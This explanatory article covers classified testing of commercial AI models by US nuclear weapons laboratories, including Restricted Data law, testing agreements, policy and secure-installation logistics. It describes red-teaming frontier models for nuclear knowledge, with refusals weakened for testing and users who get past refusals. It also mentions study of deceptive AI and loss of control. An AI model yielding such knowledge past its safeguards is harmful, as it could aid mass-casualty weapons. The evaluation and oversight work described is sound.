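# Classified testing of AI models by US national laboratories

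## Why some AI tests are done in secret by nuclear weapons laboratories

In classified testing of AI models, people who hold government secrets examine commercial AI systems to find out whether the systems could help someone cause mass harm. In the United States, this testing centers on nuclear weapons. Scientists who work on the country's warheads question a company's model and compare its answers with knowledge that federal law forbids them to share with most of the company's staff. A test is called a classified evaluation when the law makes its questions, the knowledge used to grade the answers, or its results secret.

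### The laboratories and the models

The US Department of Energy (DOE) owns 17 national laboratories, most of them run by contractors. Three of them, Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, are the weapons laboratories. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), an agency within DOE, maintains US nuclear weapons and works to stop other countries and groups from acquiring them. According to DOE's *AI* page, the department, through NNSA, leads the government's testing of frontier models for nuclear and radiological risk, and it coordinates assessments of chemical and biological threats across agencies. *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, describes a July 2026 bill that would direct the department to set up a national program for the nuclear part of this work.

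Developers and governments red-team frontier models, which are among the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, by having experts try to make them produce harmful output. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that NNSA began red-teaming Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024, and that Anthropic believes this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment.

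Red teams need government help to test AI models for nuclear weapons risks because an unusual law has kept the knowledge needed to judge the models' answers within a small group of people for about eighty years. They can test for many other kinds of harm without that help. For example, anyone who reads English can see that a model has written a convincing scam email.

### Restricted Data

The United States keeps secrets under two separate systems. Most classified information is National Security Information, a category created by presidential order. Under Executive Order 13526, which President Obama issued in 2009, information is classified only if an authorized official classifies it and the government owns it, controls it or had it produced. A war plan is therefore unclassified until an official classifies it, and the order does not cover an engineer's private idea for better tank armor.

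The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 governs nuclear information. It defines Restricted Data as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy, except data the government has declassified. The National Research Council's *A Review of the Department of Energy Classification* (1995) explains that the department reads the act to mean that such information is "born classified". It is secret from the moment it exists, without any official having to classify it, even if the government had no part in creating it. On that reading, a physicist who worked out a new warhead design at home would have written a secret document.

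The definition covers much more than DOE keeps secret. The government has declassified most of the science behind civilian power reactors. DOE's current rule, *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018) in the Code of Federal Regulations, presumes that basic physics, chemistry and engineering are unclassified, along with general descriptions of how plants produce nuclear material. It presumes that detailed designs of nuclear explosives and details of critical production steps are Restricted Data. The boundary therefore often falls between general and specific information on the same subject, and a conversation with a chatbot can cross it gradually through follow-up questions.

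The rules for privately generated information are more complicated than the phrase "born classified" suggests. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, new information that fits the definition of Restricted Data counts as such until DOE's Office of Classification has ruled on it. But only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can classify information that a private party generated without a government contract. The decision must be in writing, and DOE must then publish a notice, which need not reveal any details. Few such cases are known. Secrecy News, a newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists, first described the SILEX uranium enrichment process as the only one, then corrected itself after a current and a former head of the classification office recalled two more, one in isotope separation and one in laser fusion.

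Documents that contain Restricted Data are also never declassified automatically with age, whereas ordinary classified documents can be. A leak does not declassify the information either, so a fact can be on a public website and still be classified.

### The *Progressive* case

The best-known test of these rules began in 1978, when *The Progressive*, a left-wing monthly, commissioned the freelance journalist Howard Morland to write about nuclear secrecy. Morland had no security clearance and had taken five undergraduate courses in physics and chemistry. Over six months of reading, interviews and permitted visits to weapons facilities, he pieced together an account of how a hydrogen bomb works. The editors sent DOE a draft in early 1979, and the government went to court to stop publication.

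The magazine argued that any diligent person could find the same facts. The government replied that it could restrain publication even of public-domain information if the information, once compiled, threatened immediate and irreparable harm. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, Judge Warren (1979) sided with the government, partly because he found concepts in the article that had never been public. He also gave weight to the work of compiling the information, noting that Morland had needed "sufficient expertise to recognize relevant, as opposed to irrelevant, information".

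The injunction lasted about six months. Newspapers printed much of the secret, the government dropped its case, and the article appeared in November 1979 (First Amendment Encyclopedia, *United States v. Progressive, Inc*). No appeals court ruled on whether the Constitution lets the government suppress information that a private person has pieced together independently, and the question is still open.

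Under DOE's rule, now in the Code of Federal Regulations, a trained reviewer may classify a statement that combines two unclassified facts in a revealing way. A large collection of unclassified items can also become classified through its "selection, arrangement, or completeness". Morland needed half a year for this kind of assembly. A language model gathers and connects scattered published material in seconds for anyone who asks, so a rule written for reports and magazine articles is also important for chatbots.

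Two smaller episodes from the affair bear even more directly on testing, because they show that a question or a confirmation can reveal a secret. In October 1978 Morland had a member of Congress send DOE a list of questions about plutonium production, and DOE classified the questions. During the lawsuit, scientists at Argonne National Laboratory complained that the government's court filings had tacitly confirmed that Morland's design was substantially right, which nobody could have learned from unclassified sources. The present rule accordingly forbids people with access to Restricted Data to confirm such material, expand on it or comment on its technical accuracy when they see it in public.

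### Why a developer cannot grade the answers itself

To find out whether a new model could help design a nuclear weapon, a developer's staff can ask it, and it may produce pages of confident-sounding physics. But unless they have worked in a weapons program, they cannot tell whether those pages describe something that would work.

A weapons scientist cannot simply tell an AI company whether its model's answers are correct. Access to Restricted Data requires a clearance at the right level and, as the National Research Council notes, a demonstrated need to know the particular information. A Livermore physicist who read a transcript and told an uncleared engineer that the third paragraph was correct would be breaking the law's central prohibition. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents the industry's leading developers, reports in *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) that without realistic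 information on threats, companies struggle to work out how harm would come about, design a useful test, or decide what score should worry them.

Testing itself carries a legal risk. DOE's rule applies to anyone who generates information that could be Restricted Data, and the definition depends on what the information concerns, regardless of who or what wrote it. If a persistent red team got a model to reveal a correct, unpublished design detail, the transcript on the company's server would plausibly be a secret document, and nobody at the company could recognize it as one. This is an inference, because the rule's definitions do not mention machine-generated text, and the requirement of a written decision by the Secretary leaves the transcript's status uncertain. A company's lawyers would still have reason to discourage the experiment.

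The grader needs the answer key to tell whether a chatbot has reproduced a secret. As a harmless example, suppose outsiders know everything about a bakery's secret rye bread recipe except which of four flours, five spices and five oven temperatures the baker uses. That leaves 4 × 5 × 5 = 100 possible recipes. The bakery asks an outside food chemist to find out whether a chatbot can supply the right one. The chemist can confirm that the chatbot's recipe would make decent bread, but so would the other 99, so only someone who has seen the real recipe can tell whether the chatbot's matches it.

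The score is sensitive too. If the bakery announces that the chatbot got all three choices right, anyone with the transcript has the recipe. If it announces that exactly two were right, there are three ways for the flour alone to be wrong, four for the spice and four for the temperature, so the 100 candidates shrink to 11. A rival could then bake and taste all 11 loaves. The food chemist could have done the same with the original 100. In most of science, researchers without an answer key can run this sort of experiment instead, but nobody outside a government can settle a question about nuclear weapons that way.

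A grader without the answer key may be alarmed by fluent nonsense, which could lead a developer to block legitimate physics, or may overlook a dull-looking answer that solves a real problem.

The case for testing by the weapons laboratories is strongest for weapon design and the detailed steps of making nuclear material, and it does not cover every nuclear danger. The Frontier Model Forum left weapons development out of its own work and concentrated on theft of nuclear material and sabotage of civilian plants, where it hopes to design tests that use no classified information. Even there, it found that much of the important information, such as the weak points of a particular facility, is sensitive or classified.

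### Whether chatbots add to nuclear risk

Secret testing is worthwhile only if an AI model could significantly help someone get a nuclear weapon, and specialists disagree about whether it could.

Nuclear weapons programs have always depended on scarce people with tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that textbooks leave out. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, the political scientists Allison and Herzog (2025) argue that language models may soon stand in for some of these people. This could happen without any developer intending it, because developers train models to be good at the mathematics, coding and science that customers pay for, and the same skills carry over to weapons work. Allison and Herzog expect models to help with producing nuclear material too, for instance in arranging the centrifuges that enrich uranium.

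A simple index, RAI(t) = P(t) − D(t), compares a would-be nuclear state's ability to hide a weapons program (P) with the world's ability to detect it (D). P starts at 20 and D at 50, so the index begins at −30, with the detectors ahead. P then grows along an S-shaped curve as AI improves, while D rises in occasional jumps, because governments have tended to upgrade their monitoring after a crisis. Once P overtakes D, a secret program is more likely to succeed than to be caught. The starting numbers are a matter of judgment, and the index is intended as an aid to thinking. It shows how the detectors could lose their lead, but it does not measure what any model can do.

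The opposing view is that the physics is old and that the real obstacle is obtaining nuclear material. The Frontier Model Forum concluded from workshops it held in 2025 with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation that the main bottleneck for a malicious actor is "access to high-quality nuclear material rather than ...", so guarding plants and stockpiles may do more good than testing chatbots. The forum's members sell the chatbots, so its conclusion calls for some caution, but the view is an old one and people without that interest share it. Warren accepted in 1979 that a hydrogen bomb takes a large, sophisticated industry as well as talented scientists, and wrote that "One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement." The historical record is also consistent with this view, since only nine states have nuclear weapons today although the first atomic bombs date from 1945,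 but treaties, inspections and lack of interest explain part of that.

Montgomery argued in 2025 that states may struggle to absorb new technologies into their nuclear programs, as they did with complex hardware. Allison and Herzog answer that general-purpose AI is so widespread that most states already have people who know how to use it.

Warren's ruling also takes a middle position, which may be the most useful one for thinking about AI. Warren doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide but thought it might help a medium-sized country move faster, as "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys". His example is from the late 1930s, when French physicists working on the chain reaction did not fully account for how each fission can set off others. The point seems elementary now, but no nuclear physicist noticed the omission for about a year. Even if a model only helped a capable team avoid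 such mistakes, it could save the team a good deal of time.

Much of the disagreement depends on who is seeking the weapon. The chance of a successful weapon can be treated as the chance of getting the material multiplied by the chance of turning it into a working device. If, to use invented numbers, those chances are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10 for a terrorist group, the overall chance is 1 in 10,000. A model that raised the second figure to 1 in 2 would make the overall chance five times higher, or 1 in 2,000, but no amount of design advice could push it above 1 in 1,000. For a state that already produces the material, the first figure is close to one, so the same advice would raise the overall chance from about 1 in 10 to about 1 in 2. The forum is thinking mainly of thieves and saboteurs, and Allison and Herzog mainly of states, so both could be right. However, the argument about material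 would weaken in every case if models made the material easier to get. The forum partly allows for this, since its experts thought AI might help an attacker piece together a facility's weaknesses from public documents, plan a raid or deceive the staff.

The most useful evidence would be a measurement of uplift, meaning how much further people get with a model than without it. In the most direct study, two groups of trained scientists with no weapons background would work on the same problems. One group would have ordinary search tools, the other would also have a frontier model, and weapons designers would grade the results. A large gap would support Allison and Herzog, especially in problems about producing material and concealing the work. If the gap appeared only in design problems, the forum's position would still hold for groups that have no material. A model's exam score is weaker evidence,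 since a correct answer may be of little use to someone who lacks the skill or equipment to act on it. Historians could also help by establishing whether past programs that stalled lacked material or lacked people who knew what to do with it.

### Secret use and pre-release testing

The weapons laboratories also use AI for their own secret work, which news reports can easily confuse with testing. The Department of Energy describes AI models that speed up weapons simulations, and digital replicas of existing weapons that help predict how they will age. NNSA asked companies to respond by January 2026 with ideas for developing and deploying AI on classified systems. The main worry when using a model as a tool is that it will give a wrong answer, whereas a classified evaluation studies the model itself, and the worrying result is a right answer. Both kinds of work can share computers and cleared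 staff, so an announcement that a laboratory has installed a company's model on a secret network is not evidence that anyone there has tested it for danger. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that these partnerships also spread sensitive data across more organizations, some with weaker security than others.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department, tests major developers' models for cybersecurity and other national security risks before their public release, according to a Royal Australian Air Force briefing. Pre-release tests may or may not involve classified information, and classified tests can also take place after release. For example, NNSA's experts began to question Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024, the month after Anthropic released it.

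## Legal authority and agreements for government testing

No federal law requires a developer to let the government test a model before releasing it. A national laboratory therefore needs a company's consent to test its unreleased model, which companies give through voluntary agreements. The laboratory also needs an assignment that makes the testing part of its job. These assignments have come mainly from presidents, whose successors can cancel them. Laboratories don't need a developer's consent to test open-weight models, because they can download the published weights, the numbers set during training that determine how a model behaves.

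### The 2024 memorandum

NNSA was already red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet when President Biden gave the work a formal basis on October 24, 2024. In the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), or NSM-25, Biden divided the testing of frontier models among several agencies. The Commerce Department, through the institute that later became CAISI, would lead voluntary unclassified tests before release, covering cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and models' capacity to act on their own. Biden assigned nuclear risk to DOE instead of Commerce. The National Security Agency would run classified tests of cyberattack capabilities.

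DOE, acting mainly through NNSA, had 120 days to "seek to develop the capability to perform rapid systematic testing" for nuclear and radiological risks. It was to build and maintain computer systems for classified and unclassified tests, including tests that used Restricted Data and secret information about threats. It was also to write and update automated evaluations, in which software puts questions to a model and scores the answers. Human red teams would need an interface for questioning the models. DOE also had to work out the technical and legal means of moving models into its facilities quickly and securely.

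| Time allowed | Date | DOE's task |
|---|---|---|
| 120 days | February 21, 2025 | Develop the testing capability |
| 180 days | April 22, 2025 | Complete initial evaluations of a frontier model |
| 270 days, then every year | July 21, 2025 | Report to the president |

For the April deadline, DOE had to finish testing within 30 days of NNSA receiving the model "at an appropriate classification level", so months spent negotiating or installing the model on a secret network would not have counted. DOE had to test the model more or less as the developer supplied it and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning (further training on selected material) or other changes that might improve its performance. Testing both ways matters because someone who steals a model, or downloads an open-weight one, can make such changes too.

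The yearly report had to summarize each evaluation, judge whether the methods were adequate, and recommend any corrective action, including steps to keep a model from disclosing Restricted Data. DOE had to submit the report to the president, and the testing provisions did not require a public version. All three deadlines fell after President Trump took office in January 2025.

### What remains after the rescission

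In June 2026 Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinded and replaced NSM-25 and its associated guidance. In a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), the White House said the old memorandum had burdened the adoption of AI with "ideological mandates" and encouraged dependence on single vendors. Neither complaint concerns nuclear testing, but the rescission also ended the nuclear task, and the new memorandum contains no equivalent.

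Two of its provisions come close. Trump told the secretary of energy and the heads of defense and intelligence bodies to form partnerships with "willing private-sector companies". The partnerships may include joint red-team exercises, but their stated purpose is to secure American AI technology, for instance against rivals who copy a model by training on its outputs. Trump also asked for a plan for high-security computing that includes an AI test range for national security uses, but agencies might use the range only to check whether models are reliable enough for their own work. A classified annex was due in early September 2026. It may direct NNSA to do nuclear-related testing of AI models, but the public has no way of knowing.

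NNSA can still test models that companies volunteer. The new memorandum leaves agencies' statutory authority intact, and Congress has long made DOE responsible for controlling Restricted Data and NNSA responsible for nonproliferation work. The rescission removed a published duty with deadlines, which officials could cite when they asked for staff and money. A future energy secretary could now let the testing lapse without disobeying any public order. A DOE web page describes NNSA as the government's lead tester for nuclear risk, but the page is undated and may predate the rescission. The ATOMIC Act, which members of Congress proposed a month after the rescission, would give the work a statutory basis that a president could not cancel alone.

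### CAISI's agreements and the TRAINS Taskforce

CAISI's agreements with developers are the best documented. CAISI announced the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. Its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), announced three more on May 5, 2026, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes the center as the industry's main point of contact for testing, under the commerce secretary's direction. That role began under NSM-25 and has continued after it.

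The agreements cover joint research and evaluations before and after release. NIST reports that developers "frequently" supply models after weakening or removing their refusals and filters. Testers using an ordinary version may learn only that it declines to answer, not what it could tell someone who got past the refusal. The agreements also "support testing in classified environments", so a company that has signed one has agreed to a framework in which classified tests can take place. The announcement does not show how often such tests occur.

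By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. NIST did not break the figure down by secrecy, subject or developer, but many of the evaluations were probably unclassified, because CAISI's assigned role under NSM-25 was unclassified testing. Forty evaluations since August 2024 would average about two a month, which would be remarkably fast if each one needed a secure network and cleared weapons scientists. The number that dealt with nuclear weapons is not public.

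The laboratories join this work through the TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) Taskforce. The Commerce Department created it in November 2024 with members from the defense, energy and homeland security departments, the National Institutes of Health and ten of the national laboratories. NIST reports that evaluators from across the government may take part in CAISI's tests and regularly give feedback through the taskforce. A Los Alamos physicist could therefore help test a model under CAISI's agreement, without DOE negotiating its own. Taskforce membership does not grant access to nuclear secrets, so a colleague from another agency might not be allowed to see how the physicist graded an answer.

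Developers also have to consider who else in the government will learn the results. In November 2026, PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) reported that officials at the center, by then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. NIST did not publish the text of the agreements with its announcement, so outsiders cannot tell whether the agreements limit the sharing of results. The administration also finalized a separate voluntary framework for frontier models in August 2026, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that it had not released the document. A coalition letter from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) urged Trump to release it.

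### The legal form of an agreement

The legal form of an agreement affects who pays for a test, who owns the results and who bears the loss if something goes wrong. The 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI were memoranda of understanding. NIST's 2026 announcement does not state the legal form of the later agreements. A national laboratory can also use a cooperative research and development agreement or do the work at another federal agency's expense.

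| Form | Who pays | Who owns the results | Who is liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorandum of understanding | Each side covers its own costs | Often unstated; each side keeps what it brought | Usually unstated; the memorandum seldom creates duties that a court would enforce |
| Cooperative research agreement | The partners share the costs; the company may pay the laboratory, but the laboratory may not pay the company | Each side usually owns its own inventions, and the government gets a free license to use them | The company usually covers injury claims over products it develops from the work |
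| Work for another agency | The other agency pays the laboratory's full cost | Normally the government, on terms that the agencies agree | The agencies divide responsibility; the developer needs its own agreement |

A memorandum is the quickest agreement to write, and it suits a first trial in which both sides want to learn what is possible. But it would leave the developer with little in writing to enforce if a laboratory employee mishandled a model's weights, which may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars to produce.

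Congress designed cooperative research agreements to help companies turn government science into products. The agreements protect a developer's trade secrets and let the laboratory withhold commercially valuable data from the project for up to five years. These protections are attractive to AI companies, but a safety test is unusual as joint research because the company may hope it finds no problems, and the company helps write the work plan.

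When another agency pays for the testing, the laboratory does not depend on the developer's money. For example, CAISI could pay Livermore to run a nuclear evaluation. The developer would not be a party to that arrangement, so its own agreement with CAISI would have to allow CAISI to share the model with Livermore. A developer can also hire a national laboratory directly at full cost. It would then be paying its own examiner, as companies pay their financial auditors, and readers of the result would have reason to ask how freely the laboratory could report unfavorable findings.

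When test results are secret, a developer might own the transcript of its model's answers but still have no right to read it, because the Atomic Energy Act controls Restricted Data regardless of who paid for the work. The act also bars patents on inventions that are useful only in atomic weapons. Liability is complicated because private contractors run the three weapons laboratories, so an agreement needs to specify whether the developer's partner is the contractor, DOE or both.

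### The terms of an agreement

Any sound agreement starts by setting the scope of the test, including which dangers the laboratory will examine and what its staff may do with the model. Without these limits, a laboratory that received a model for a safety test might later use it for weapons simulations, which the developer may want to sell as a separate service or may not want to support at all. Trump's June 2026 order on testing models' cyber skills, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), contains a useful checklist for this part of a contract: confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure.

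The agreement should also specify exactly which versions of the model will be tested. Testing a version with reduced safeguards measures the model's knowledge, while testing the release version measures how much of that knowledge a member of the public could extract. A reassuring result for one version does not show that the other is safe. Since developers keep updating their models, the parties also need to agree on how large a change requires a new test. Further training on physics would be a sensible reason to retest, unlike a new screen layout.

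Testing has to fit the developer's release schedule. Under NSM-25, DOE had 30 days to evaluate a model and up to 30 more to share the result with the Commerce Department's institute, which was the main channel for warning developers of serious danger. If both steps took the full time, a developer that released its model 45 days after handing it over would have heard the result 15 days after release. An agreement can prevent this by setting a date for a preliminary warning and stating whether the developer will wait for it.

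A classified test may require putting a copy of the model's weights on government computers. To protect the weights, the developer will want to know where the copy is, who can open it and whether the system records each use. It will also want proof that the copy has been destroyed, since a laboratory is unlikely to return a drive that has held nuclear secrets.

The parties should agree in advance which officials will see the result and what the developer will learn in unclassified form. They should also agree whether the developer may tell customers that the test took place. Otherwise a company could advertise a completed evaluation as government approval, when it shows only that the government tested the model.

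An exit clause covers what happens if either side leaves the agreement, including unfinished tests, the deletion of weights and continuing duties of secrecy. It became more important in 2026, when the government broke with Anthropic and Trump signed NSPM-11. The memorandum requires agencies, as far as the law permits, to end contracts with companies that have repeatedly acted against White House policies on AI. Agency heads may make exceptions for up to a year, and the permitted reasons include "test and evaluation arrangements". The government could therefore keep testing a developer's products after it stops buying them, but only under an exception that has to be renewed.

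### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX made further voluntary promises in an accord with Trump that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes the accord as "morally binding". Meta head Mark Zuckerberg said companies would review risks internally, bring in outside auditors and evaluators, and have their boards study the auditors' reports (The Hitavada, *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’*, 2026).

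The accord does not appear to cover classified testing. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dated commitments that followed in December. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee. None of these commitments mentions classified tests, clearances or the national laboratories, and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. The signatories also differ from CAISI's partners. Microsoft has an agreement with CAISI but did not sign the accord, while Meta and Nvidia signed it but are not among the five developers whose agreements CAISI announced in 2024 and 2026.

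An auditor without a security clearance could check that the model a laboratory tested was the one the company released, and that the company made the changes it had promised. Both checks need only unclassified records, but the testing agreement must let the company keep those records and show them to an auditor. The auditor could not read classified findings or judge whether they were correct.

### Proposals to make testing compulsory

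Several bills would require DOE to test AI or prepare to test it. Senator Luján's office (2023) promoted one that would have directed NIST and DOE to build shared facilities for testing AI, arguing that no other agency had the computing and data resources to build and test advanced systems. The Department of Energy AI Act of July 2024 included risk evaluation in a program worth $2.4 billion a year for five years. AGORA's legislation database entry, *Department of Energy AI Act*, lists that bill as defunct. Neither bill became law.

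U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), proposed by Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would go much further by imposing a duty on developers. It would give DOE 90 days to set up an evaluation program offering "standardized and classified testing". The program would cover every developer of a system trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers would have to hand over their code, training data, weights and training details on request. Nobody could release a covered system without complying, and a violation would cost at least $1 million a day. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

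The bill would let a developer release a model that tested badly, as long as the developer took part in the testing and gave DOE everything it asked for. DOE would give the developer a formal report and, within 360 days of enactment, recommend to Congress a permanent system of oversight, which might include licensing. The bill would therefore give the government information first, and any decision to block dangerous models would come later.

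Nuclear weapons are also a small part of what the bill covers, and its text does not name them. They would fall under the risk that foreign adversaries or terrorists turn an AI system into a weapon. DOE would also have to study deceptive behavior by AI systems, loss of human control, threats to infrastructure, and damage to civil liberties and the labor market. The weapons laboratories' secret knowledge is of little use for studying most of these risks.

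Legisletter's *S. 2938*, a page that tracks the bill, shows no action since its referral to a Senate committee on September 29, 2025, the day it was introduced. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

The sponsors argue that risks are growing "unchecked and underreported" (Senator Hawley's office, *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First*, 2025). Brundage et al. (2026) give a related reason, which is that outsiders cannot reliably judge whether leading developers' safety claims are accurate. A voluntary system makes this worse because the developer with the most to hide is the most likely to stay away. It also puts cooperative companies at a disadvantage. If a careful company delays a release by a month for testing and its rival does not, the rival gains a month of sales. A legal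 duty would impose the same delay on both.

The Trump administration prefers cooperating with AI companies to regulating them. When the bill appeared, the White House was warning that regulation could hamper innovation and competition with China, according to Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025). Robles' *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026) reported that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them at the signing of the accord a year later. Trump's June 2026 order also bars interpreting its testing provisions as authority for compulsory licensing.

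A government store of every leading company's weights would also be a major target for spies. Companies forced to take part may supply only what the law demands, without the engineers and special model versions that willing companies can provide. Some lawyers would probably challenge the seizure of trade secrets. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property that the government may have to pay for taking. But it also held that a company generally has no claim to payment if it submits data as a known condition of selling a regulated product, so the bill might well survive.

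The threshold of 10^26 operations is a more serious weakness because it measures the computation used to train a model rather than the danger the model poses. If a model needs 2 × 10^26 operations to train this year and better methods cut that to a third by next year, an equally capable model would need only about 0.7 × 10^26 and would fall outside the law. DOE could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only after Congress passed a resolution approving it.

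Secrecy also weakens one of the usual arguments for regulation. Tech Policy Press, criticizing the administration's classified reviews, points out that government approval of drugs and vehicles involves published criteria, public comment or records that courts and independent experts can eventually examine. A compulsory nuclear-risk test would cover reluctant developers, but most of the public still could not check the laboratory's work.

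For nuclear risk, a much narrower duty would avoid many of these problems. Congress could require developers to offer NNSA a reduced-safeguard version of their most capable models before release, with a fixed period for testing, but not require them to provide training data or source code. It could define the covered models by their scores on unclassified physics and engineering tests, which would include efficient models that fall below a computing threshold. The weights would still need protection, and NNSA would need enough staff and secure computers to finish on time. Otherwise, models would be released untested when the fixed period ended or, if the period were open-ended, releases would be blocked until NNSA could finish testing.

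## Running a company's model on classified computers

A weapons scientist cannot type a secret question into an ordinary chatbot, because the question would go to the company's servers, which are not approved to hold it. For a fully classified test, the laboratory therefore has to put the model on a computer that is allowed to hold nuclear secrets. The government must approve both the computer and the room it is in.

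### Secure rooms and authorizations to operate

A sensitive compartmented information facility, or SCIF, is a room or building that the government has approved for work with its most closely guarded intelligence. It is soundproofed, alarms protect it when it is empty, and visitors leave their phones outside. DOE's nearest equivalent for nuclear secrets is a vault-type room. This is an alarmed room in a guarded part of a site, where staff can leave classified papers and computers out instead of locking them in a safe. The weapons laboratories also have SCIFs because they handle intelligence too.

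Each computer system in an approved room needs its own authorization to operate, a formal decision that it may process information up to a stated classification level. The staff who run the system first write a security plan, which covers matters like who can log in and how new software gets installed. Assessors then check whether the protections work and list the weaknesses they find. A senior official reads the plan and the findings and decides whether the government should accept the remaining risk. The decision applies to a particular system with a particular purpose, so installing a large AI model on a machine that previously ran only weapons simulations may require a new review.

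An authorization can build on an earlier one. If a cloud provider's data center is already approved, a new project's staff can rely on the existing findings about guards, networks and hardware, and need to document only what they add. This can save months compared with setting up a new machine.

### Moving a model onto a classified system

NNSA's procedure for installing outside AI models is not public, but the general rules for classified computers make the main steps fairly predictable.

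The testers first choose a classification level high enough for the most sensitive information they expect to type or read. Classified information has a level (Confidential, Secret or Top Secret) based on how much damage its release would do, and it may also belong to a category such as Restricted Data. A system approved for Top Secret intelligence is not automatically approved for Secret information about warhead design. A higher level lets the testers ask about more, but fewer people and computers are approved for it.

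They then need a host that has both the authorization and enough AI chips. Suppose a model's weights are a trillion numbers of two bytes each, or two terabytes in all. If each chip has 96 gigabytes of fast memory, the model needs at least 21 chips to load and more to hold conversations, so an ordinary classified office computer could not run it.

The weights should travel in one direction only, onto the classified computers. The developer encrypts the files and calculates a hash, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the files. Laboratory staff scan the files for malicious software, then either carry them across on a drive, which stays on the classified side, or send them through a data diode, a device that physically allows data to flow only one way. Copying two terabytes at 10 gigabits per second would take about 27 minutes, so the paperwork is likely to take far longer.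 On the classified side, staff recalculate the hash to confirm that they have the right files.

The model also needs serving software, which loads the weights onto the chips, passes questions to the model and returns its answers. Such software often downloads components from the internet, checks licenses online and reports errors to its maker. Engineers have to package every component in advance and disable anything that waits for an outside reply. If the software crashes, engineers cannot simply send the developer the conversation that caused the problem, because it may be classified.

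Before the real test, staff should give the isolated copy and the developer's copy the same unclassified exam, because testers might otherwise mistake a badly installed model for a safe one. If the developer's copy answers 70 percent of 1,000 questions correctly and the isolated copy answers 69 percent, chance could easily explain the difference. A score of 55 percent from the isolated copy would suggest a faulty installation.

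The testers also need to use a single, unchanging version of the model. They record the hash of the weights, the standing instructions that precede each conversation, and settings such as the amount of randomness in the answers. Developers often change their public chatbots, but a grader with a fixed copy can question the same model again months after a puzzling answer.

The system then logs every session, including who asked what and how the model replied. Graders need this record, and security staff can use it to spot anyone using the model for unapproved work. The developer normally watches for misuse of its products but cannot see these conversations. The log may become the most sensitive record from the test because it reveals the laboratory's concerns and contains any correct answers the model gave.

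Finally, a trained reviewer has to clear anything that leaves the classified system. Staff treat the material as classified at the system's level until a reviewer decides otherwise, even if it looks harmless. Useful information can still get out this way. NNSA gave Anthropic a list of warning signs for dangerous nuclear conversations, and the company used it to build a nuclear classifier. Anthropic reports that the list was written at a classification level its staff could read.

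### Four possible arrangements

There are other options besides putting a copy of the model on a government computer. The ratings in this table are judgments based on how each arrangement works, since nobody has published a comparison of actual tests.

| Arrangement | Security of nuclear secrets | Speed | Fidelity to the public product | Protection of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government classified cloud | High, though the provider's staff must also be trustworthy | Fast once the cloud has authorization | Medium; the developer may be able to supply updates and filters | Good if the developer keeps some control over access |
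| Laboratory supercomputer | Very high; the laboratory controls the whole system | Slow the first time | Low to medium; usually a fixed copy with few extra features | Depends on the laboratory's staff and the agreement |
| Secure room at the developer | High if the room, computers and company all have approval | Slow to set up, then fast | Medium to high; the developer's engineers are nearby | Very good; the weights stay on the company's premises |
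| Cleared experts on an ordinary connection | Low; the experts must keep secrets out of their questions | Very fast | Complete | Very good; no extra copy exists |

Classified clouds have an advantage because companies already use them to supply AI to the government. Scientific American reports that in late 2024 Anthropic made Claude available up to the Secret level on a platform run by Palantir, a data-analysis company with many defense customers. Microsoft advertises cloud services accredited for work from unclassified to Secret. Secret accreditation would not be enough for a Top Secret test, and neither source mentions Restricted Data.

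A developer can also keep some control over a model that runs in a cloud. mitú's *The United States government is mad that Anthropic won't let them* quotes OpenAI's statement about its agreement with the Pentagon: "We retain full discretion over our safety stack", meaning the protections around the model. OpenAI added that it deploys its models through the cloud and keeps cleared employees involved. A testing agreement could use similar terms, which would let the developer's engineers fix a faulty installation themselves.

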